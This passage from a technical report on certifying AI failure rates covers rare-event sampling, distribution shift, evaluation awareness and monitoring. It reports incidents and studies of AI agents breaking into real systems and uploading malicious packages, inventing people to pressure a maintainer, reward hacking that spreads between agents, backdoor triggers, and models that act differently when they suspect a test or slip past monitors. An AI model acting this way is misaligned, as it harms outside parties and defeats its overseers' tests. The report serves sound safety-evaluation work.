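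The target was for 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. For GPT-2 answers of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 answers and plain sampling about 92 million. Even with the training of the copy included, the method used about 950 times less computing power than plain sampling. The reduction was much smaller for complex events. When three specific tokens had to appear in any order, the method used at best 11 times less computing power than plain sampling, and it used more for four of the five events tested.

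These models are tiny by current standards, and a factor of ten is a loose target. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the true probability could be anywhere from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. For harmful answers, Yang and colleagues cite work by Angell and colleagues that reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 at probabilities around 10⁻⁴. That method also needs examples of the failure to start from.

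Dorman and colleagues estimate the probability of rare outputs without training a second model. Their program cuts an existing answer at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high scores on the property of interest. They measured how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as in 4.2 million ordinary answers, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. They also found that the hardest texts were often long strings of repeated syllables, to which the model gave a high probability. But when Yang and colleagues tried this method with a limited computing budget, they observed no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. The method can miss failures that look nothing like the answers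 it already has, because it changes answers piece by piece.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

A one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. If *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are increasingly serious near misses, each included in the one before, and *F*ₖ is the failure itself, then

*p* = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₖ given *F*ₖ₋₁)

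Suppose testers can score each call by how close the advice line came to recommending rest. They run 1,000 calls and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They then vary those 100 to produce 1,000 calls that score at least as high as the lowest of the 100, and again keep the top 100. If the 100 calls kept after six rounds are all failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. If the rounds are independent, the typical error is about 23 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18 million calls to be as accurate.

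This only works if the score rises before a failure happens. If the name of one medicine always triggers bad advice, a call that mentions a different medicine may score no higher than any other call. The first round can then discard every call that might have led the testers to the failure, and the estimate leaves that failure out.

Wang and colleagues designed SCARCE to learn the score from data. For attacks on a chatbot, it scores each answer along the direction in which a judge model's internal numbers vary most. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent either way. The test also involved no rare failures. The attacks succeeded 5 to 25 percent of the time, and the probabilities became small only when Wang and colleagues multiplied them by the assumed share of hostile users. When they switched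 to another style of attack, the error was about 42 percent until they recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new style, and no such examples exist for attacks that have yet to be invented.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits answers while the model is still writing them. At regular intervals, a program sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. For example, an unfinished answer with a weight of 0.001 might become ten copies with weights of 0.0001. The original model then continues each copy separately. The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the answers, but poor sorting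 makes it vary more than an estimate from plain sampling.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Averaged over 40 repetitions, estimates from three versions of the method differed from the reference value by 1 to 5 percent, while those from two methods that alter the sampling differed by 10 and 35 percent. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, which gives it a typical error of 28 percent, and single estimates varied by more than the probability itself. Comparing each method with plain sampling is fairer, and the best version needed about half as many answers as plain sampling did.

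The stronger argument for weighted ensembles is that they can stay accurate if regulators change their definition of failure. Liu and colleagues prepared each method to find severely toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The two methods that alter the sampling then gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because they had concentrated on severe cases and sampled few milder ones. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2 percent of the reference value. A regulator that widens its definition should therefore ask for new samples if the developer used an altered model.

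### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how the model will respond to the worst of 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by measuring the failure probability *pₓ* of every prompt in the test. This can be above zero even if the model refused every time the testers looked. They define *Q*(*n*) as the level that *pₓ* exceeds for only one prompt in *n*, and find that it approximately follows a power law:

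−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

The method estimates the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest values in the test and extends the curve to larger *n*. Suppose *Q* is about 1 in 9 million for *n* = 100 and about 1 in 3,000 for *n* = 1,000. Then −ln *Q* halves from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in *n*, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 2 percent of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 14 percent.

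Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

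Like RoMA's bell curve, this forecast depends on a curve keeping its shape beyond the data. But Jones and colleagues extend the curve by only two or three orders of magnitude, and they checked their forecasts against real results at that scale. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from their failed attempts would make that assumption false.

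Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method splits the network's internal state for each input into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method can therefore estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has managed to trigger, but only if the two parts vary independently.

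### Scoring the estimates

For a regulator, an estimate that is ten times too low is usually worse than one that is ten times too high. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule reflects this. If *p* is the true probability and *r* the reported one, the penalty is

*p*/*r* − ln(*p*/*r*) − 1

When the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a report of 10⁻⁷ gets a penalty of 6.7 and a report of 10⁻⁵ a penalty of 1.4. A report of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. Their alternative adds up a penalty over every value *t* between the report and the truth:

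penalty = ∫ |*t* − *p*| / (*t* + ε)^*a* d*t*

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and *a* sets how much more heavily the rule penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When *a* is 1.5, the rule penalizes both about equally, and when *a* is 2, it is close to Wu and Hilton's rule. The rule is "proper", meaning that an assessor minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her honest best estimate.

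Parulekar and Liu used this rule to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new splitting method that searches the model's internal states. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. With equal penalties, the splitting method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A regulator should therefore choose the penalty before it compares methods, just as it should set δ before a test.

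The comparison is least certain for the rarest events. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion reference runs would contain only about four occurrences, so the typical error would be 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu say that their method may rely on internal states that no real text would produce, and they don't regard its estimates as certification.

### Checks for missed failures

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which shows whether a few answers dominate the estimate. As a share of the *n* weights, it is

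(Σ*w*)² / (*n* × Σ*w*²)

This equals 1 if all the weights are the same and approaches 1/*n* if one is much larger than the rest. In the example where the altered advice line almost never recommended rest, all 500 failures had the same weight, so this check would have given a value of 1 even though the estimate was a tenth of the true value. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that testers can't tell from the weights they observe whether they have found every route to a failure.

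Dorman and colleagues ran several independent searches and discarded results where the searches disagreed too much. They also compared their estimates with ones made using only half the steps. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly their full value, so they claim only that those estimates have the right order of magnitude. Agreement between searches is weak evidence that they found all the failures, since they may all miss the same ones.

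A regulator could test a method better by requiring developers to run it on events like Yang and colleagues' tokens, which are as rare as the failure in question but have probabilities the regulator can calculate. A method that misses these events is unlikely to find a more complicated failure. Plain sampling can also expose a serious underestimate. For example, three failures in 10,000 ordinary calls would be enough to reject an estimate of 10⁻⁶.

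Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, because it estimates how often the judge flags an answer. In the first example, acceptable answers have a weight of about 2, so one false alarm in 1,000 runs would add 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.00001. But the false alarm would have 100,000 times the weight of a real failure, so a human reviewer would know to check that answer first.

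### Lower and upper bounds as evidence

A developer might give a regulator an estimate, a guaranteed lower bound or a guaranteed upper bound. These justify different decisions, even though they may look like the same kind of number.

| Figure reported | If it is above δ | If it is at or below δ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without a guarantee | Reason to investigate | Reason to test further |
| Guaranteed lower bound | The system fails | No conclusion |
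| Guaranteed upper bound | No conclusion | The system passes |

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the failure probability for a single prompt. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. Their program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If the judge has classified those answers correctly, the total can't exceed the true failure probability, which also includes any harmful answers the program missed.

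For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the lower bound on the probability of failure was about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The same amount of ordinary sampling produced no failures and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2 percent. The true value could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 120,000. If a regulator had set the limit δ at 10⁻⁹ for this prompt, the model would fail, but with a limit of 1 percent, the bounds would not show whether it passed or failed. A limit for the whole operating domain would be harder to test this way, because the lower bound has to be multiplied by the prompt's share of all use.

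A lower bound can't show that a system is safe, because a poor search also produces a low bound, and a program that explored nothing would return zero for any system, however dangerous. Nazeri and colleagues' program returned zero for Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, which shows only that it found no harmful answer within its budget. To get an upper bound from the tree, the program would have to add up the probabilities of the harmless answers instead. If those it found had a total probability of 99 percent, the failure probability could be at most 1 percent. For a δ of 10⁻⁶, it would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of 99.9999 percent, which is usually impractical because there are too many ways to word a harmless answer.

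SCARCE comes with what Wang and colleagues call an "upper envelope", which guarantees with 95 percent confidence, under their assumptions, that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true failure probability. An estimate of 10⁻⁵ then implies a true value of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. Despite the name, this is only a lower bound on the failure probability, so the true value could be far higher than the estimate.

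Of the methods here, only plain sampling gives an upper bound without assumptions about where the failures are. Engineers could combine it with importance sampling by drawing half the answers from the original system and half from the altered one. No weight could then exceed 2, which would prevent the wild overestimates. But a failure that the altered system never produces would appear only half as often as in plain sampling, so ruling it out would take twice as many trials. A rare-event search can quickly give a regulator grounds to reject a system, but the regulator still needs billions of ordinary trials to certify one at 10⁻⁹, or good reason to believe the search has covered every way the system can fail.

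## Whether a bound survives emergent behaviour

A statistical test bounds the failures of one system on the kinds of input the testers gave it. The bound may not cover emergent behaviour, which can first appear in a newer model, on an unfamiliar input or in different surroundings. Researchers use the word "emergent" for at least three phenomena, each of which affects the bound differently.

### Abilities, traits and groups

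*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On simple arithmetic, for example, scores were close to zero for small versions of GPT-3 and rose sharply for larger ones.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) reply that such jumps often come from the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 8 to 33 to 77 percent. With partial credit, most of the jumps disappear. Later work has narrowed the dispute. Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities stay at chance level until a model's error in predicting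 text falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024) could sometimes predict a jump by giving smaller models extra training on the task.

Partial-credit scores offer a regulator little reassurance, because many failures are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with ten steps succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time if each step works half the time, and about 35 percent of the time if each step works 90 percent of the time. A certificate for a small model therefore doesn't carry over to a larger one. But testers who run the larger model directly don't need to resolve the dispute over emergence.

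Training a model to do one unwanted thing can also make it misbehave in ways the developers didn't train. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selection of unrelated questions, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

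Anthropic reported a related result in September 2026. It had trained a variant of its Claude Opus 4.8 model in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In a simulated exercise with no honest solution, this variant attacked a mock version of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. Changing how a model learns to code may therefore also change how likely it is to break into computers.

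Finally, new behaviour can arise among agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) even if each behaves well alone. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents attacked the real Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes one agent that recognised the attack as out of scope but reasoned that the task was impossible and its "peers [were] doing it", and concluded, "We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the group's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

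### Why a bound can cover unforeseen failures

The best argument for a probabilistic measure is that testers don't have to foresee how a system will fail. Suppose 5 percent of heart-attack callers mention the cost of an ambulance, and the advice line fails 40 percent of them but only 0.5 percent of the rest. Its failure probability is then about 2.5 percent. A random sample of 1,000 heart-attack calls would contain about 25 failures, enough to reject the system at a δ of 1 percent, even if no one noticed the connection with cost.

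Probabilistic risk assessment has no such protection. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume analysts can identify in advance how a system can fail, which is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. If analysts leave a failure out of the assessment, it adds nothing to the calculated risk, even though a random sample would count it each time it occurred.

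This argument has two provisos. The tests must resemble use, and someone must recognise the failure when it occurs.

### The gap between testing and use

The cost of breaking the first proviso has a simple upper limit. Let *x* be everything the system receives in one trial, including its surroundings, and let *f*(*x*) be the probability that it fails on *x*. If *x* occurs with probability *P*(*x*) in testing and *Q*(*x*) in use, the failure probabilities *pₜ* in testing and *pᵤ* in use differ by

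*pᵤ* − *pₜ* = Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

Inputs that are rarer in use than in testing can only lower this sum, so leaving them out gives a value at least as high. For the remaining inputs, *f*(*x*) is at most 1. Therefore

*pᵤ* − *pₜ* ≤ Σ (over *x* with *Q*(*x*) > *P*(*x*)) [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)]

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, written TV. It is 0 if testing and use are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The result is

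*pᵤ* ≤ *pₜ* + TV

Suppose testers have shown that a system fails at most once in a million trials, but 0.1 percent of its use is unlike anything they tested. If the rest of its use matches the tests, the total variation distance (TV) between testing and use is 0.001. The bound in use is then 0.000001 + 0.001, or about one in 1,000, which is a thousand times weaker than the bound from testing. More testing of the same kind won't help, because even a proof that the system never fails on the tested inputs would leave a bound of one in 1,000.

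This is the worst case, in which the system fails on every unfamiliar input. If it fails on 1 percent of them, its failure probability in use is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, still 11 times the tested bound. That probability stays below two in a million only if the system fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can show without testing some of them.

The same gap matters much less when the limit is less extreme. If tests bound the advice line's failure probability at 0.9 percent, the gap raises the bound to 1 percent, which still meets a δ of 1 percent.

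The bound also depends on whether use contains new inputs or only a different mix of familiar ones. If no input is more than *M* times as common in use as in testing, then *pᵤ* ≤ *M* × *pₜ*. Doubling the share of callers who play down their symptoms can therefore at most double the failure probability, from one in a million to at most two in a million. For the same change, the total variation inequality gives a useless bound of about 10 percent.

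The gap is harder to keep small for agents, because their own actions lead them into new situations. If each step has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leading to a situation unlike those tested, about 63 percent of 1,000-step runs will encounter such a situation at least once.

Testers can't measure TV directly either, but they can train a classifier to distinguish test calls from real ones. If it classifies a share *a* of an evenly mixed batch correctly, TV is at least 2*a* − 1, so 60 percent accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.2. This method can show that tests are unrealistic, but it can't show that they are realistic enough, because a classifier that does no better than chance may just be a bad classifier.

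### When the testers were wrong about the test

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 went wrong because the testers were mistaken about the test environment. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

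Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. The untested share of use was cybersecurity exercises that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within their scope.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made a different assumption, that agents would not use internet access against real people. It had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that the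 task had no permitted solution, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that error.

These incidents show how much a failure rate depends on the domain. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs from its four incidents, or one in 69 million. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 481 million transcripts came from other models or tasks, or from settings without internet access, so the lower rate mainly reflects how rarely the dangerous conditions arose.

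The UK runs weren't independent trials either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. The usual formulas for an upper bound would therefore give a misleading answer for these 122 runs.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use could behave well in one and badly in the other. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability on 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. That implies a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the two, so the inequality can't give a bound below 42 percent for that mix of tests and real use. Some of the tests looked quite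 artificial, though, and a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on it.

More recent evidence suggests that some models do. After the UK incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack on the open-source project with a simulated internet. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. The researchers think this improvement over earlier Claude models may come partly from its greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test, since models that suspect this generally don't attack.

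Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's replication of a flawed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In all of these harmful runs, the models treated the network or the people in it as fake in their written reasoning, which was correct in the replication.

A regulator should therefore treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because some models also write this in real use. A clean run is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test. Suppose a system passes 299 runs but mentions a possible test in 239 of them. If only the other 60 count, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence rises from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. Even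 4.9 percent may be too low, since a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

Finding out what a model will do requires running it, not just asking it. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

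### Agents that copy each other

Other agents in an agent's surroundings can greatly change its probability of failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

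When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's previous work, in which work that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". In the first round, 33 percent cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions about accepting code that passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

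All these agents had the same weights, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. If a share *s* of agents can see an accepted cheat, the figures imply

share of agents cheating = (1 − *s*) × 4% + *s* × 94%

When *s* is 10 percent, 13 percent of agents cheat, and when it is 50 percent, 49 percent do. The share *s* also grows as more agents cheat, so a small change at the start can have a large effect later.

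Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked better, but mainly if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. Of the agents who saw a warning, 20 percent cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled and 82 percent when it was labelled as accepted.

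In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

It is unclear how general this is. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Still, the experiments are better evidence of influence than the message board in the Hugging Face attack,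 because Vaid controlled what agents saw in most of them.

A certificate for a single agent therefore shouldn't cover teams unless testers have run the agent in teams. Agents that influence each other don't give independent results, so each network counts as one trial. If testers ran 12 separate networks of 256 agents and no agent cheated, they would have 12 independent trials, not 3,072. The upper bound on the probability that a network contains any cheating would be 22 percent at 95 percent confidence.

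### Failures that nobody notices

The second proviso is that someone recognises a failure when it happens. Anthropic did not discover one incident from January 2026 until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch in which the model also had internet access. A count of known failures that spring would have left this incident out.

As with the antacid advice in the earlier example, a judge built to catch advice to rest may miss every case of an emergent failure, such as a system talking callers out of giving their address.

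Defining a failure by a recorded effect, such as "the agent changed something outside the test network", also covers attack methods that nobody has invented yet. UK AISI discovered its incident in much this way, when general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Failures are much harder to define this way when their effects take months to appear or aren't recorded by any machine.

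### Narrowing the domain

One reply to these problems is to certify less, as Levy and Perl do by limiting their certificate to the tested domain. Unfamiliar inputs will still arrive, so the system needs a gate that catches them, like the monitor they propose for cars. Let τ be the share of use outside the domain and *g* the share of it that the gate catches. Then

*pᵤ* ≤ *pₜ* + τ × (1 − *g*)

With a tested bound of one in a million and τ at 0.1 percent, a gate that catches 99 percent of unfamiliar inputs gives a bound of 11 in a million. The gate would have to catch 99.9 percent to lower the bound to two in a million. Testers then face the earlier problem, because they have to estimate *g* from inputs that are, by definition, unlike the ones they have.

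A physical barrier is more convincing than a detector because it doesn't have to recognise anything. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test networks had really been cut off from the internet. But many customers want agents because they can use the internet. A barrier is therefore much less suitable for a general-purpose assistant than for an advice line, which needs only a telephone connection and a way to call a nurse.

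### Estimating the chance of something new

The figure of 0.1 percent for unfamiliar use doesn't have to be a guess. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once to estimate how often the next event will be of a new type. If *N*₁ types have occurred once in *n* observations, then

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

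To see why, suppose type *i* has probability *qᵢ*. It stays unseen for *n* observations with probability (1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of all unseen types is Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ *n* × *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives the same sum as before, except that the exponent is *n* − 1 instead of *n*.

Suppose the hospital group sorts 100,000 past calls into types by symptom and manner of speaking, and 100 types occur only once. The estimated probability that the next call will be of a new type is 100/100,000, or 0.1 percent. If another 50 types occur twice, the estimate's typical error is about 0.014 percentage points.

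The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. New types almost never appear if all calls about the chest count as one type, but nearly every call is a new type if calls must match word for word. A company could make its system look thoroughly tested by choosing broad types, so the regulator should choose them, preferably so that the system behaves similarly on all calls of a type. That is hard to check for a language model, which may respond differently to small changes in wording.

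The method also can't support a claim of one in a million from 100,000 calls, because the smallest estimate above zero is then one in 100,000. It assumes that future calls come from the same source as past ones. A hospital can use it to find out that callers are more varied than its test set, but Anthropic couldn't have used it to find out that someone had left the internet connected.

### Watching the system in use

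Monitoring doesn't require testers to predict how use will differ from testing, and it can limit the damage. If a monitor catches each failure independently with probability *c*, it misses an average of (1 − *c*)/*c* failures before catching one. That is one failure for *c* = 50 percent and 99 for *c* = 1 percent.

Anthropic ran its existing monitors on three of the 2026 incidents, which provides some evidence of how well monitors work on unexpected behaviour. One monitor that read both actions and reasoning flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But in another incident, the monitor needed the reasoning. It caught an attack by an internal research model only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm it was doing. A developer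 should therefore run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't.

A filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's, possibly because its attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but the company built them recently to detect attempts to escape a test environment, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure.

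Monitoring also takes time to work. UK AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on the 28th. A three-day delay may be acceptable if someone can still withdraw the malicious code, but not if a caller has died in the meantime.

### Testing again after a change

Mythos 5 shows why Levy and Perl are right to require a new test after every significant update, and why that may not be enough. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful. Anthropic chose it but now considers omitting the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Rerunning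 the same tests did not reveal how much the change mattered. A regulator should therefore add new situations to the domain after each incident, as Anthropic has done with exercises that have no permitted solution.

Frequent updates also make each test more demanding. Suppose a company updates the advice line every month, and the regulator wants no more than a 5 percent chance of certifying any bad version in a year. Each test then needs a confidence level of about 99.6 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, that takes 546 clean calls instead of 299, which is easy, but a limit of one in a billion would take about 5.5 billion clean trials every month.

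A system's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Vaid's agents went from rarely to almost always cheating because of what appeared in a shared file. If the hospital's system works with a booking agent from another company, an update to that agent could change how the advice line behaves without anyone at the hospital knowing. The certificate for such a system should have an expiry date, and its owner should have to report new tools, permissions and partner systems as well as new versions of the model.

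## Severity and the combination of risks

A failure probability counts every failure equally, so it does not measure risk on its own. Suppose Systems C and D each fail once in 10,000 uses. Every failure of System C causes 1 unit of harm, such as a wasted trip to hospital. Ninety-nine percent of System D's failures also cause 1 unit each, but the other 1 percent cause 10,000 units each. Over 100 million uses, each system fails about 10,000 times. System C causes about 10,000 units of harm and System D about a million, although both meet a δ of 10⁻⁴.

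Structural engineers have the same problem. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a load 0.01 kilonewtons above a structure's strength counts as the same failure as a load 100 kilonewtons above it, while a load just below the limit doesn't count at all. A law that defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths likewise treats 51 deaths like 50,000 and ignores an accident that kills 49.

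### Expected harm and the exceedance curve

The simplest correction is to multiply each harm by its probability and add the results. The sum is the expected harm, E[*H*], where *H* is the harm from one use and is zero if the use goes well. The residual-risk formula that He and colleagues use also covers this case if *f*(*x*) is the amount of harm in a scenario instead of 0 or 1. System C has an expected harm of 0.0001 units per use and System D about 0.0101, or 101 times as much.

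Very different hazards can still have the same expected harm. A 10⁻² chance of losing 1 unit and a 10⁻⁸ chance of losing a million both have an expected loss of 0.01. Over a million uses, the small loss occurs about 10,000 times, and the total rarely differs from 10,000 by more than a few hundred. The large loss has a 99 percent chance of never occurring. If it does occur, it costs a million at once, which could bankrupt an insurer who had charged the same premium for both.

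The exceedance curve keeps this information. For each level of harm *h*, it gives the probability that one use causes more than *h*:

*G*(*h*) = P(*H* > *h*)

For System D, the curve starts at 10⁻⁴, falls to 10⁻⁶ at 1 unit and reaches zero at 10,000 units. The area under it is the expected harm: 1 × 10⁻⁴ + 9,999 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0101. A regulator can set limits at several points on the curve, much as the FAA sets a different probability limit for each class of severity. But the curves for two hazards may cross. The hazard with the small loss is more likely than the one with the large loss to cause some harm, but less likely to cause more than 1 unit, so the curves alone don't determine which hazard is worse.

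### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst share β of uses. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the level of harm that a use exceeds with a probability of at most β:

VaR_β(*H*) = the smallest *h* for which P(*H* > *h*) ≤ β

CVaR_β(*H*) = VaR_β(*H*) + E[max(*H* − VaR_β(*H*), 0)] / β

When β is 1, CVaR is the expected harm, and as β approaches zero it approaches the worst possible harm.

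| Measure | System C | System D | 10⁻² chance of losing 1 | 10⁻⁸ chance of losing a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |
| Expected harm | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of more than 1 unit | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| VaR, β = one in a million | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, β = one in a million | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Systems C and D are equally safe when measured by value at risk, and the million-unit loss is the safest hazard. This matters for certification because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, a limit on failure probability is equivalent to a limit on value at risk. The probability of harm above *t* is at most δ exactly when VaR_δ(*H*) is at most *t*.

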